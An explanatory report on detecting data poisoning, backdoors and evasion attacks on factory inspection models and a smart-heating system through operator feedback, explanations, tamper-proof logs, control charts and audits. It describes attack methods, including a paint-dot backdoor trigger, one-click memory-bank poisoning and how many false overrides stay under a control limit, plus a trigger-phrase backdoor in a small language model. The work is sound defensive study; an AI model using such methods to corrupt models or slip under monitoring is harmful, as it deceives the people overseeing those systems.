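# Detecting data poisoning and evasion attacks through user feedback and explanations in deployed industrial AI

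## Poisoning, evasion and the feedback a deployed industrial model receives

Factories use machine-learning models to inspect parts, forecast demand and predict when equipment will fail. Attackers can sabotage these models in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from, so that it learns something false. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged but alters its input so that it gives a wrong answer. In many of these systems, people correct the model's outputs and see an explanation of each one. In 2021, a group of European researchers suggested that these people's reactions could help expose both attacks.

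On a hypothetical production line for metal brackets, a camera photographs each bracket, and a model turns the photograph into a reject score between 0 and 1. Brackets that score above 0.5 go into the reject bin. An operator sees the photograph, the score and a heatmap (a coloured overlay on the areas that raised the score), and can overrule the model in either direction. Once a month, engineers retrain the model on the old photographs plus the operators' corrections. The system therefore repeats a cycle of prediction, explanation, feedback and retraining, with a slightly different model each time.

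*From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (Szklarzewski, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a real inspection tool with an arrangement like the one in the invented bracket example. It was built with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Inspectors used to open each photograph in a viewer and log their verdict in a spreadsheet. The new tool shows them a heatmap and outlines suspected defects, and they accept each outline, reject it or redraw its edge. The team wants to use finished inspections to train later models, which would create the same feedback loop as in the bracket example.

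Their tests also give an idea of how much honest disagreement to expect in such a loop. Of the 19 models they tested on 1,224 photographs of shiny metal parts, the best on the pooled set scored 0.77 out of 1 on a measure that weighs good and defective parts equally. Inspectors will often overrule a model like that for good reasons, so an override alone is not a sign of an attack.

### Poisoning

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define data poisoning as an attack during training in which the adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or changing examples. On the bracket line, an attacker would do this through the operators' screen. Anyone with an operator's login, whether a resentful employee or an outsider with a stolen password, can write into next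 month's training data.

The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker gives training examples the wrong label. For example, if someone labels cracked brackets as good and engineers retrain the model on those labels, the new model passes cracked brackets. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes random flips, which lower accuracy across all classes, from flips aimed at one class, which leave overall accuracy mostly unchanged. Random flipping may require altering a large share of the data, as Vassilev and colleagues note, and the damage usually shows up in performance figures that the company already tracks.

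Attackers do more damage when they choose carefully which labels to flip. In one experiment that Ramirez and colleagues review, optimised flips multiplied the error rate by 6.0 on handwritten digits, 4.5 on spam and 2.8 on breast cancer data. But that attacker knew much more than a stolen login provides: the learning algorithm, its loss function (the quantity that training minimises), the features and the whole training set.

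A backdoor is a form of poisoning that teaches the model to misbehave only when a cue chosen by the attacker appears in the input. On the bracket line, the cue could be a dot of blue paint. The attacker dots some cracked brackets and labels them as good, so the model learns that blue dots mean good parts. It still judges undotted brackets correctly, so a routine accuracy check doesn't reveal the backdoor, and months later a batch of dotted, cracked brackets passes inspection.

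A backdoor attack requires access to both the training data and the parts themselves. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require both kinds of access. The first demonstration, in 2017, used a small patch on the image as the trigger. Later work poisoned face recognition systems using real sunglasses and earrings as triggers, so a dot of paint on a part is a plausible trigger too.

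Documented poisoning outside the laboratory is rare, and none of the incidents in the NIST report happened in a factory. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours of its release in 2016. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted near-copies of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware classification service, until it misclassified that family. All three systems kept learning from whatever outsiders submitted, just as the bracket line keeps learning from whatever insiders submit.

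The report also covers an attack closer to industry, which researchers devised against the detectors that monitor industrial control systems for intrusions. Plant signals drift over time, so companies often retrain these detectors on fresh data. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can train the detector to ignore the real attack later.

A single false correction can do more harm when it takes effect at once than when it is mixed with thousands of honest ones in a monthly retraining. The system in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) applies each correction immediately. It builds on PatchCore, an inspection model that stores a "memory bank" of small image patches from good parts. For a new photograph, it computes 784 patches, measures each one's average distance from its nine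 nearest neighbours in the bank, and takes the largest of these distances as the score for the whole part. When the operator clicks "normal" on a wrongly rejected part, the software adds that part's patches to the bank, and similar parts pass from then on.

The smallest fully trained bank that Abbas and colleagues tested held 470 patches, so one click can submit more patches than the bank already holds. They cap the bank's size and recommend a filter that admits a patch only if it lies unusually far from everything in the bank. The filter is meant to keep out redundant patches, so it would do little to stop an attacker and may even help one. If someone marks a cracked bracket as normal, the patches that show the crack are the unfamiliar ones, so the filter admits them. This is an inference from the design, because the study had no live operators and simulated all feedback from correct labels.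 Abbas and colleagues expect mislabelling to do the most harm when the bank is small.

### Evasion

An evasion attack changes only the input the model receives at prediction time. The attacker might wipe oil over a scratch, shine a lamp into the camera, or change some pixels in the image file before it reaches the computer. Vassilev and colleagues point out that people often can't perceive such changes. Operators would then see a normal photograph and could notice the attack only from an odd prediction, which matters for any detection scheme that relies on them. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can compute the change directly. An attacker without that knowledge can still submit trial inputs and observe the predictions, but on a production line each physical trial uses up a part and may leave a record.

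Ramirez and colleagues use "evasion" only for manipulation that needs no knowledge of the training data, while the NIST definition covers any manipulation of inputs to a finished model. The NIST definition is more useful to a factory operator who can't tell what an attacker knows.

The camera model works as well as before once the oily brackets stop coming, but a poisoned model stays poisoned until someone resets or repairs it. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) reproduced this difference with staged attacks on heating systems.

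### What operators send back

A feedback signal is any user behaviour that gives information about the system's output. Operators give explicit feedback when they state a judgement, such as a corrected label ("this bracket is good") or a rating of the model's verdict. Implicit feedback has to be inferred from what operators do. If an operator takes a bracket out of the reject bin and puts it back on the line, they have overridden the model, and the software can infer a label from that. If the operator lets 400 verdicts pass without correcting any, the software can also treat that as a sign that they may all have been right.

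An operator may also be silent because they weren't looking. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) covers a pilot on a working line at the Silverline factory, where a robot arm with a camera inspected extractor hoods. Eye-tracking recorded an 82% drop in the number of times operators looked at the component during inspection. The designers wanted this drop because it means less visual work. But it is a problem for anyone who plans to treat silence as agreement, because operators' silence is weaker evidence about the parts when the system relieves them of more of the inspection.

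Operators can give feedback on the explanation as well as on the verdict. Suppose a model correctly rejects a cracked bracket, but its heatmap highlights a patch of glare instead of the crack. An operator who can only confirm or overrule the verdict will confirm it. Letting the operator mark the explanation as wrong would reveal that the model got the right answer for a bad reason, as it might with a half-learned backdoor. The boundary corrections in the Los Alamos tool are close to this kind of feedback, but they are also noisy. Szklarzewski and colleagues observe that experts may agree that a defect exists and roughly where it is, but still draw its edge differently.

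### Explanations as numbers

To monitor explanations a program needs them in numerical form, and the usual form is feature attribution, which assigns each input feature its share of one output. Suppose the bracket model looked at only three features: the length of any dark line on the metal, the brightness of the glare, and how far the drilled hole sits from its proper place. The average bracket gets a reject score of 0.10. One particular bracket gets 0.80, and the attributions are +0.55 for the dark line, +0.20 for the glare and −0.05 for the hole, which is almost exactly where it should be. The sum works out:

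0.10 + 0.55 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.80

Another bracket might also score 0.80, with +0.05 from the line, +0.65 from the glare and nothing from the hole. The model rejects it too, and only the attributions show that glare was the reason.

Two methods for computing such numbers appear often in the literature. One is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It adds the features to the calculation one at a time, records how much the score changes when a given feature is added, and averages that change over every possible order (six orders for three features). The results always add up to the difference between this bracket's score and the average score, as they do above.

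LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, makes many altered copies of the input and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted formula to the outputs, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily. The weights in that formula are the attributions, so they describe the model's behaviour around this one bracket and can shift somewhat with the random choice of copies.

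A real camera model takes many thousands of pixels as input instead of three features, and its attributions appear as a heatmap. Some heatmaps are not attributions, however. The one in Abbas and colleagues' PatchCore system plots the same patch distances that produce the score. It shows where the part looks unfamiliar, but it can't conflict with the verdict as a separately computed explanation might.

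### Measuring a detector

Here, a detector is a second program that examines feedback, explanations or inputs and raises an alarm when they suggest an attack. Suppose operators on the bracket line enter 10,000 corrections over some months, 50 of them malicious. The detector flags 40 of the 50 malicious corrections and 199 of the 9,950 honest ones.

The detector flags 80% of real attacks (its detection rate) and 2% of harmless cases (its false alarm rate). With 50 malicious corrections among 10,000, it raises 239 alarms, of which 40 are real. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is therefore about 17%, and about five out of six investigations end with an engineer questioning an honest operator. If 500 of the 10,000 corrections were malicious, the same two rates would give a precision of 68%. A test set with a high proportion of attacks therefore makes any detector look more usable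 than it will be in a plant where attacks are rare.

Most detectors produce a suspicion score, and someone has to choose the threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks and raises more false alarms. Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under this curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC is useful for comparing methods, but it covers every threshold, including those with false alarm rates that no factory would accept.

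Researchers use AUC to measure how well inspection models detect defects as well as how well detectors catch attacks, and the two uses are easy to confuse. With the patch filter off, about 13 simulated corrections raised the AUC of Abbas and colleagues' inspection model from 0.826 to 0.972 on photographs of toothbrushes. This increase doesn't measure attack detection, but it shows that a few clicks can change what an inspection model accepts.

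### Where the proposal comes from

*STARdom* (Rožanec, Zajec and colleagues, 2021), a blueprint for AI systems in manufacturing from two EU-funded research projects, suggests that user feedback could reveal attacks. It divides such a system into modules, including one that makes forecasts, one that explains them, one that collects users' feedback, and an active learning module that picks the cases on which a human label would help most. According to the entry for the explanation module, users assess the explanations, and their assessments can be used, among other things, to measure how good the explanations are, find bias in the model and "detect potential poisoning and evasion attacks".

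Rožanec and colleagues' proposal consists only of that clause. They don't say which pattern in the feedback would indicate an attack, and they give no algorithm and report no test. Their reasoning is presumably that people who know brackets will object when a tampered model rejects parts over a reflection or passes them because of a blue dot, and that a burst of such objections could indicate an attack.

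This approach has two difficulties. First, a dirty lens or a new coating from a supplier could set off the same burst without an attacker. The new coating is a case of concept drift, an ordinary change in the world that the model hasn't yet adapted to. Second, the blueprint's forecasting module also uses the feedback to improve, so the feedback meant to expose poisoning is also one way to introduce it. Someone who can submit false labels can presumably also approve the explanations that follow from them. The paper doesn't address this.

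The team built part of STARdom and tested it on demand forecasting with real company data. This part included daily forecasts, LIME explanations, recommendations on transporting goods, and an interface for explicit and implicit feedback. They did not build the active learning module or the module for simulated scenarios. An earlier version of the forecasting models was in production, but the newest models and the other components were not. The team still planned to apply STARdom to defect detection, the setting of the bracket example.

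*Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (Rožanec, Novalija and colleagues, 2022) describes the successor architecture at much greater length. Inspection had become a case study by then, with models checking photographs of logos printed on shavers, supplied by Philips, for double or interrupted prints. The paper no longer includes the claim about detecting attacks. The explanation module now passes explanations to users and input to the decision-making module, and its description no longer mentions attacks or users' assessments.

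STARdom already included a security layer against poisoning and evasion. Its successor gives that layer two named parts, a repository that matches defences to specific attacks and a policy manager that enforces the chosen policies. Poisoning comes up in the literature review, with the example of a poisoned model that misses flaws in circuit designs. A line on future work, about using active learning to assess cyberattacks in real time, is the closest the paper comes to the earlier claim. Rožanec and colleagues don't explain why they dropped that claim. They do state that they implemented the components separately and did not put them into production together, so no one could have tested the claim in a complete loop.

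Researchers in the shaver study gave people checking logos a hint about where a defect might be. They compared three sources for the hint: Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from a neural network's last convolutional layer; DRAEM, an anomaly detector; and the most similar picture already labelled. The similar picture worked best. Labelling took 30% longer, but the precision of the labels tripled and missed defects fell by more than 80%.

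So what people see on the screen greatly changes the labels they give. Their feedback is not an independent check on the model, because an attack that distorts the hints could also distort the labels honest operators give. The study had few participants and no attacker, and it is unclear from the results whether bad hints harm labelling as much as good hints improve it.

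## What to record, and what each attack would show

What operators see on the screen influences the labels they give, so a correction is hard to interpret without a record of what was displayed. If an operator marks a rejected bracket as good, an engineer investigating later will want the photograph, the heatmap, the version of the model that produced the score, and how often this operator usually overrules the model. Nobody can reconstruct all of this afterwards, so the company has to start recording before any attack and continue long enough to learn what an ordinary month looks like.

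*Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025) asked practitioners which measures they consider, document or log, and conventional ones such as accuracy and precision got the most responses. But accuracy can miss an attack. In one backdoor experiment described below, it rose as the attack took hold.

### Who could attack, and through which channel

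A resentful operator has the most options. Operators can enter false labels, and they know which defects the model tends to miss. They also handle the brackets, so one of them could carry out the blue-dot attack alone.

Someone with a stolen operator account can enter the same labels but can't touch the parts. Bugeja and Persson (2022), in *A Data-Centric Anomaly-Based Detection System for Interactive Machine Learning Setups*, studied this kind of input in a university room, where software used sensor data and people's reports from a phone app to determine what was happening. They treated meetings reported before 08:00 or after 19:00 as anomalies, along with any report from someone other than the two regular users. Neither rule would flag an intruder who uses a regular user's account at midday.

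A compromised camera, or malware on the computer that stores its pictures, changes the inputs instead of the labels. This causes evasion immediately and can later cause poisoning, because the altered pictures go into the next retraining with whatever labels the operators gave them.

A supplier might deliver bad training photographs or a ready-made model with a backdoor. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its counterparts in six other countries, advises operators of critical infrastructure to find out who can view or modify their plant data and to ask how vendors access it, especially from the cloud or from abroad. Poisoned photographs or models from a supplier never pass through the operators' screen, so the feedback log has no record of their arrival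 and, at best, contains signs of the damage they cause.

### What the log should contain

Bugeja and Persson's log has seven fields: the time, the person or service acting, the device, the type of activity, whether the message is data or a command, the attribute it concerns, and the value. That is enough to spot a stranger reporting a meeting at night. But there is no field for a model version or an explanation, so an investigator couldn't tell whether a label was a reasonable response to what the person saw. For the bracket line, each entry should contain:

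- the time of the model's verdict and, separately, the time of the feedback
- the operator's account and the workstation
- the photograph, and the serial number of the bracket so that someone can find the actual part
- the model version
- the score and the verdict
- the explanation, both as numbers and as the heatmap on the screen
- the feedback, whether a label, a rating, an override or nothing, and the operator's reason for it

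The two times matter because feedback in industry often comes late. *Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems* (2024) describes how operators may label a fault only once its effects are large enough for people to measure, or at the next inspection round. A correct alarm raised before then appears to be false.

If engineers retrain a model monthly, the log can identify each version by date. In Abbas and colleagues' system, each correction edits the memory bank immediately, so thirty corrections in a shift make thirty versions. The log would have to record which patches each correction added, or nobody could remove them later.

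Storing a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, also helps. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing this hash with a trusted registry before loading the model. The paper is about applications built on language models, but the check is easy to apply to other models. It would reveal that someone had swapped the bracket model for another, but not that the training data was poisoned, because then the company's own engineers would have built the bad model and registered its hash.

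Each explanation also needs the model's version number. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, found that explanations produced before a retraining were consistently less faithful to the new model than ones produced afterwards, even where the relation between features and target had stayed stable. An engineer who runs an old photograph through the retrained model will not get the explanation the operator saw.

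The reason field comes from Rožanec and colleagues, who recommend that planners record why they adjusted a demand forecast so that others can evaluate the adjustment later. On the bracket line, a short menu (glare, dirt, new coating, missed defect) would help distinguish a dirty lens from an attack. An attacker can also pick a reason, but it has to fit the photograph.

CISA and its partners recommend logging timestamps, inputs and outputs, and giving the AI an identity in the log that is distinct from any user's. Otherwise a verdict that no one looked at could be mistaken for one that an operator approved. Their example of an audit trail doesn't mention feedback or explanations, so a plant that follows it exactly would still lack the data to detect attacks this way.

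### Why the attacker must not be able to edit it

An attacker who can edit the log can remove the evidence. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* describes two staged attacks on a heating system that learned each household's preferred temperature from manual adjustments. The first injected 40 false adjustments, alternating between 7.5°C and 10°C, within 20 minutes. The second spread the adjustments over an hour and hid them from the log that residents could see. The learned preferences still shifted, and residents could see that on another page, but some relied on the log alone. One told the interviewers that with nothing in the log, they wouldn't consider it an attack.

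Bugeja and Persson assume that the adversary can't manipulate the log, and rely on access control to ensure this. *SecMLOps* (2026), a framework for securing machine-learning operations, requires an immutable audit log for every retraining and approval of each new version by two people in different roles. *Atlas* (2025) extends record-keeping to suppliers by requiring an authenticated record of every change to a model, so that a buyer can detect skipped or out-of-order steps.

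For the bracket line, a simple arrangement would be to send each entry immediately to a separate computer, run by people who don't work on the line, that accepts new entries but no changes. If each entry includes a hash of the one before it, deleting or rewriting an old entry breaks the chain from that point on.

Even a perfect log can contain false entries. If someone uses an operator's stolen login to approve a cracked bracket, the log will show that the operator approved it. If a camera is compromised, the log will store whatever picture it sent. The log includes the serial number so that someone can find the bracket and inspect it.

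### Which signals should move, and when

The table assumes monthly retraining. "Tested" means that one of the two experiments discussed below the table covered the entry. Neither experiment took place in a factory. "Expected" means that the entry is an inference from how the attack works.

| Signal | Label flipping | Gradual poisoning | Backdoor | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Rises at once if the false labels arrive as overrides. After retraining, rises only if someone sees the new errors. Expected. | Stays normal in any one shift, creeps up over weeks. Expected. | Barely moves, since the attacker needs few labels. Expected. | Rises at once if operators see the errors, then returns to normal. Expected. |
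| Disagreement among users | Rises at once, if two people label the same parts. Expected. | Rises slowly, around one account. Expected. | Rises at once, but only on marked parts. Expected. | No change if everyone sees the same altered photograph. Expected. |
| Ratings of explanations | Fall after retraining. Expected. | Fall over months. Expected. | Fall after retraining, on marked parts only. Expected. | Fall at once on attacked parts, if the heatmap looks odd. Expected. |
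| Attribution profile | Moves after retraining. Expected. | Moves a little at each retraining. Expected. | Moves after retraining. Tested, with mixed results. | No change on stored reference photographs, moves at once on attacked ones. Expected. |
| Model parameters | Move at the next update. Tested. | Move a little at each retraining. Expected. | Move after retraining. Tested in a simple model. | No change. Tested. |

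Two of the "tested" entries come from the heating study. Its model had only two parameters, the temperature a household would want if energy were free and its sensitivity to price, and false adjustments changed them almost immediately. To test evasion, the researchers tripled the energy prices the system received for five hours, which changed the temperatures it chose but not the model's parameters. A neural network has far too many parameters to check this way, and they all change somewhat at every retraining, even without an attack.

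The backdoor entries come from *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026). They planted a rare word in a growing share of widely forwarded Telegram messages, so that a classifier learned to treat the word as a sign of popularity. At the highest share, the classifier misread 88% of the attacker's messages, up from 28% with no planting. Accuracy on validation data rose from 0.73 to 0.89 because the planted word made the task easier. Drift in the attribution profile rose from 0.10 to 0.18, where 0 means no change from the reference. Because the model was linear, its attributions were its coefficients, so this result covers both rows of the table.

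That drift is of limited use for detecting attacks. Shakhovska and colleagues set the limit for acceptable drift at 0.20, and even their strongest attack stayed below it. In a second test, they planted a trigger phrase in the training data of a small language model and checked its explanations on clean inputs. The check missed the attack, which worked nearly every time. A factory that monitors explanations on reference photographs without blue dots could miss an attack in the same way.

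In the only field data on corrections during attacks, corrections fell, although a rise was expected. Households in the heating study made an average of 31.3 manual adjustments in the three normal weeks and 20.5 in the four weeks with attacks. Over the same periods, resets of a single learned profile rose from 0.7 to 6.1. The participants knew that attacks were coming, and the researchers had taught them to respond with a reset, so these figures are weak evidence of how unwarned operators would behave. They do suggest logging every control that people might use when they distrust the model, including switching it off, because a log of corrections alone would have shown only a drop in activity during the attacks.

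Ratings can also change without an attack. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people corrected a simulated object detector. Giving feedback could lower their trust in it and their impression of its accuracy, whether or not it improved afterwards. Asking for ratings may therefore be enough to lower them. A factory should ask the same way each time and let the ratings settle before using them as a baseline.

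Recording disagreement among users also takes preparation, because normally only one operator judges each bracket. The software would have to send a random sample of brackets to a second person who can't see the first verdict.

Gradual poisoning is hard to detect by comparing the current model with last month's, which was already slightly poisoned. The comparison needs a fixed reference. *SecMLOps* recommends a "golden dataset" of verified clean examples, at least 10% as large as the training data. An early model that engineers trust could serve the same purpose.

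The "no change" for evasion also depends on engineers keeping the affected period out of the training data, because honest corrections can turn evasion into poisoning. In the heating system, the model learned from the energy price and the temperature the resident chose at each manual adjustment. A resident who turned up the heating while the price was falsely tripled would have taught it that the household wants warmth when energy is expensive. On the bracket line, malware might erase a crack from a photograph. If an operator holding the bracket then correctly marks it as cracked, the next model learns to reject a photograph of flawless metal.

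### How many false overrides fit under a control limit

Factories already have a tool for deciding when a rate is unusually high, the control chart. For a proportion such as the override rate, *P Chart*, a page in a statistics manual from the University of Minnesota Morris, gives the limits as

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the normal rate and n is the number of parts. Suppose the line handles 1,000 brackets a shift and operators normally override 2% of verdicts. The upper limit is

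0.02 + 3 × √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000) = 0.033

or about 33 overrides in a shift instead of the usual 20. An attacker could add 13 false overrides to an average shift without crossing it. In such a shift, 39% of all corrections would be false.

Pooling shifts greatly reduces the number of false overrides an attacker can add undetected. Over 20 shifts, the same formula gives a limit of 2.3%, or 459 overrides against a normal 400, which allows about three false ones per shift. It makes sense to run a per-shift chart to catch a sudden burst and a monthly chart to catch a slow increase, and to check the monthly chart before retraining.

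Charting overrides separately by direction also reduces the number an attacker can add unnoticed. If half of the normal overrides turn "reject" into "good", the limit for that direction is 19 per shift, and an attacker who wants cracked brackets passed can add nine without exceeding it. Charts for individual accounts would reduce that number further.

These figures assume that each bracket has the same small chance of an override, independently of the others. About one ordinary shift in 400 would then cross the upper limit. Real overrides come in clusters, for example when the lens is dirty, so the company should check the limits against its own past shifts before relying on them.

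The chart also has a lower limit, at about 0.7%. A shift with six or fewer overrides is worth checking, because operators may have stopped paying attention or the model may be passing parts it used to reject.

### Errors that nobody inspects

Suppose label flipping has trained the model to pass cracked brackets. Operators check the reject bin, but passed brackets go straight to packing, so nobody sees these errors or overrides them. The override rate may even fall. Software that treats missing feedback as approval will count each of these errors as a success.

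One remedy is a random audit. Suppose the company inspects 5% of passed brackets by hand, and ten bad ones slip through per shift. Each has a 95% chance of escaping the audit, so the probability of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40

in one shift, and 1 − 0.95^50 = 0.92 in five. This assumes that auditors recognise every defect they see. If they recognise half, the figures fall to 22% and 72%. In *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), experts inspected data from 16 poisoning attacks and in the worst cases missed 85% or more of the poisoned items. At that rate the chances would be 7% and 31%. That is probably too gloomy for brackets, since attackers often design poisoned data to look innocent and a crack is still a crack.

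A model that hasn't been attacked also passes some bad brackets, so catching one doesn't prove an attack. The audits have to start early enough to show how many the model normally passes.

The other remedy is to plant parts with known defects in the stream. Rožanec and colleagues did something similar when they mixed synthetic images into manual inspection to keep people alert. Defects become rarer as manufacturing improves, and tired inspectors then let the few remaining ones through. Planted brackets could test the model as well as the operators. If poisoning has made the model pass a third of all cracked brackets, five planted ones have an 87% chance of exposing at least one error in a single shift, whereas the audit needs about 50 inspections a shift to reach 40%. Planting also doesn't depend on an auditor recognising the defect, because the right answer is already known.

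But planted items only contain defects that someone thought of. A model with the blue-dot backdoor would correctly reject all five cracked brackets and pass the test. A random audit can find a dotted bracket, but only after the attacker has started using them. Planted items also fail if an insider knows which ones they are, so the company must keep the list away from the production line. It must also retrieve any planted items the model passes before they reach a customer.

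Planted items are a cheaper way than random audits to check after each retraining that the model still catches familiar defects. Random audits are better against a deliberate attacker, because the attacker chooses the defect. The audited parts have to be chosen at random. Active learning often asks people about the cases where the model is least certain, so it would probably miss a dotted bracket that a model with a well-learned backdoor is quite certain is good.

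## How well users and operators notice attacks

Three of the five signals in the table of attacks (overrides, disagreement and ratings) change only if people notice that something is wrong and react. The best evidence on whether they do comes from a study of ten homes in England, in which researchers attacked a heating system for four weeks while the residents watched for attacks. Earlier sections used this study's logs. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* describes the model and the interviews, and *Doing cybersecurity at home* (Vasalou, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports how many attacks each household caught.

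The study took place in homes rather than factories, and the residents were not typical users. The researchers trained them to spot attacks and paid them £10 in vouchers for each attack they diagnosed, on top of £120 for finishing the study. Most were highly educated, and nine of the ten households came from the researchers' own networks. People who had not been warned about attacks would probably do worse.

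### Seven weeks with Squid

The researchers built a heating app called Squid and fitted a motorised valve to one radiator in each home. Eighteen people used it for seven weeks in early 2023. Squid sets a target temperature for the room and changes it every half hour with the price of energy, so the radiator heats less when energy is expensive. It learns the trade-off between warmth and price from the residents, updating its model each time someone changes the temperature by hand. Each household has five models, called profiles, for different parts of the week.

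The households first used the system for three weeks. Then the researchers attacked it in front of the residents and showed them how to find the attack in the log and undo it by resetting the affected profile to its default. Over the next four weeks, they attacked each household's system six times without warning. Two attacks were open poisoning, with the false adjustments visible in the log, and two were concealed poisoning, with those entries hidden. The other two were evasion attacks, in which Squid received tripled energy prices for five hours.

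All the attacks made the room colder, and the researchers timed most of them for hours when residents expected to be at home. The poisoning also kept the valve's motor buzzing, because the false temperatures alternated. A real attacker could have made less noise by sending the same temperature every time.

### One attack worked through

Squid's model is a straight line:

target temperature = b + s × price

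Here b is the temperature the household would want if energy were free, and s is the change in temperature for each extra penny per kilowatt-hour. Squid fits the line by Bayesian linear regression. It starts from a default guess, keeps track of how uncertain that guess is, and shifts it with every adjustment. The default is b = 22 and s = −0.245. At 12.5p, the average price in the study, the model therefore chooses

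22 − 0.245 × 12.5 = 18.9°C

Write μ for the pair (b, s), Σ for the matrix that records their uncertainty, x for the pair (1, price) and y for the temperature a resident chose. One adjustment then changes the model as follows:

new Σ⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ + β x xᵀ

new μ = new Σ × (Σ⁻¹ μ + β x y)

The constant β = 0.33 sets how much weight the model gives a single adjustment. In the default model, b has a variance of 1, s has a variance of 0.01, and their correlation is −0.3, so their covariance is −0.03.

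Suppose an attacker injects forty adjustments, half at 7.5°C and half at 10°C, all while the price is 12.5p. Their average is 8.75°C. Because every adjustment comes at the same price, the new prediction at that price is a weighted average of the old prediction and 8.75°C. The weight on the false data is

w = v / (v + 1/(40β))

where v is the variance of the model's own prediction at 12.5p:

v = 1 + 2 × 12.5 × (−0.03) + 12.5² × 0.01 = 1.81

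That gives w = 1.81 / (1.81 + 0.076) = 0.96, and the new prediction is

0.04 × 18.94 + 0.96 × 8.75 = 9.2°C

In the full update, the free-energy temperature b falls from 22 to 18.6 and the line's slope s goes from −0.245 to about −0.76, so the household appears extremely reluctant to pay for heat. At 5p the poisoned model would set the temperature to 14.8°C. At 20p the formula gives less than 4°C, so Squid would fall back on the valve's minimum of 7°C.

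These figures assume a profile in its default state, as it is just after a reset. Households made about six adjustments per profile in the first three weeks. If a profile already held six genuine adjustments to 19°C at the same price, the attack would lower the prediction to 10.4°C instead of 9.2°C, so ordinary use gives little protection.

Forty adjustments were also far more than the attacker needed. Starting from the default model, a single false adjustment to 8.75°C lowers the prediction to 15.1°C, and ten averaging the same temperature lower it to 10.2°C. Ten adjustments would therefore have done most of the damage while leaving a quarter of the traces in the log.

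The evasion attack needs no training data. If the true price is 12.5p and Squid receives 37.5p, the default model chooses

22 − 0.245 × 37.5 = 12.8°C

while b and s stay as they were. A room at 12.8°C is cold, but genuine prices in the study went as high as 35p, and at that price the same model would choose 13.4°C. Squid also rounds to the nearest half degree, so the attack would have produced a target of 13°C where the most expensive honest half hour produced 13.5°C. A resident looking only at the temperature could hardly tell them apart. Software could have done so easily in this example, because the tariff caps the price at 35p and anything higher must be wrong.

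### What the households caught

The table combines the detection results that Vasalou and colleagues report. "Identified" means the household also worked out the type of attack.

| Attack | Staged | Noticed | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open poisoning | 20 | 20 (100%) | 90% |
| Concealed poisoning | 20 | 19 (95%) | 45% |
| Evasion | 20 | 8 (40%) | 10% |

Five households noticed an evasion attack, and three of them also noticed a poisoning attack. The counts by type add up to 47 correct diagnoses, but the paper reports 48, and its discussion gives the number of households that noticed an evasion attack as four, not five. These discrepancies are much too small to affect the gap between poisoning and evasion.

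Residents had more chances to notice the poisoning attack than the evasion attack. A poisoned profile stayed cold until someone reset it, so a resident who was out during the attack could still discover it in the evening. The evasion attack ended by itself after five hours and did not change the displayed model parameters, which many residents had learned to check.

The residents also had no sense of what energy should cost. The study used historical prices that no participant paid, and twelve of the eighteen ignored them and looked only at temperatures. One explained, "I don't have a reference point." Bracket inspectors do have a reference point, since they know what a crack looks like. But an operator who sees only a score and a heatmap may likewise have little idea of what score is normal.

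Some people noticed the cold, looked up the price, and decided that Squid was behaving sensibly. The price was false, but they had understood the model correctly. It does choose a low temperature when energy is expensive, and the explanation on the screen accurately showed what it had done. Malware on the bracket line could have the same effect by painting a scratch onto a photograph. The heatmap would correctly highlight the scratch, and the operator could conclude that the rejection was justified.

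The two papers disagree about one such case. Both quote a resident who reasoned that Squid must think the price was very high. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* presents this as a successful detection, while Vasalou and colleagues present it as an example of high prices making the cold seem plausible. Detections are hard to count when a person can see exactly what is happening and still be unsure whether it is an attack.

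### False suspicions

Half of the households also suspected attacks that hadn't happened, eight times in all. Some of these suspicions arose because valves buzzed from ordinary hardware faults. In one home, the central thermostat was in another room, which left the room with the valve colder than expected. Other residents didn't recognise the default model's behaviour after a reset.

Households diagnosed 48 real attacks and raised eight false suspicions, so 86% of their suspicions were right. That figure depends heavily on how often the researchers attacked. Ten households over four weeks make 280 household-days, so a household raised a false suspicion about once every 35 days, or ten times a year. If a household were attacked once in ten years and people stayed equally watchful, they would raise more than a hundred false suspicions for every real attack they caught. But people would become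 less watchful, which would reduce both false suspicions and detections.

Participants became less watchful even within the four weeks. Fifteen began by checking the app for attacks regularly, often every day, but five of them later stopped and waited for a physical sign. One said, "I forgot about it and realised the room was cold." A factory may go for years without an attack, and its operators will not be paid for each one they find.

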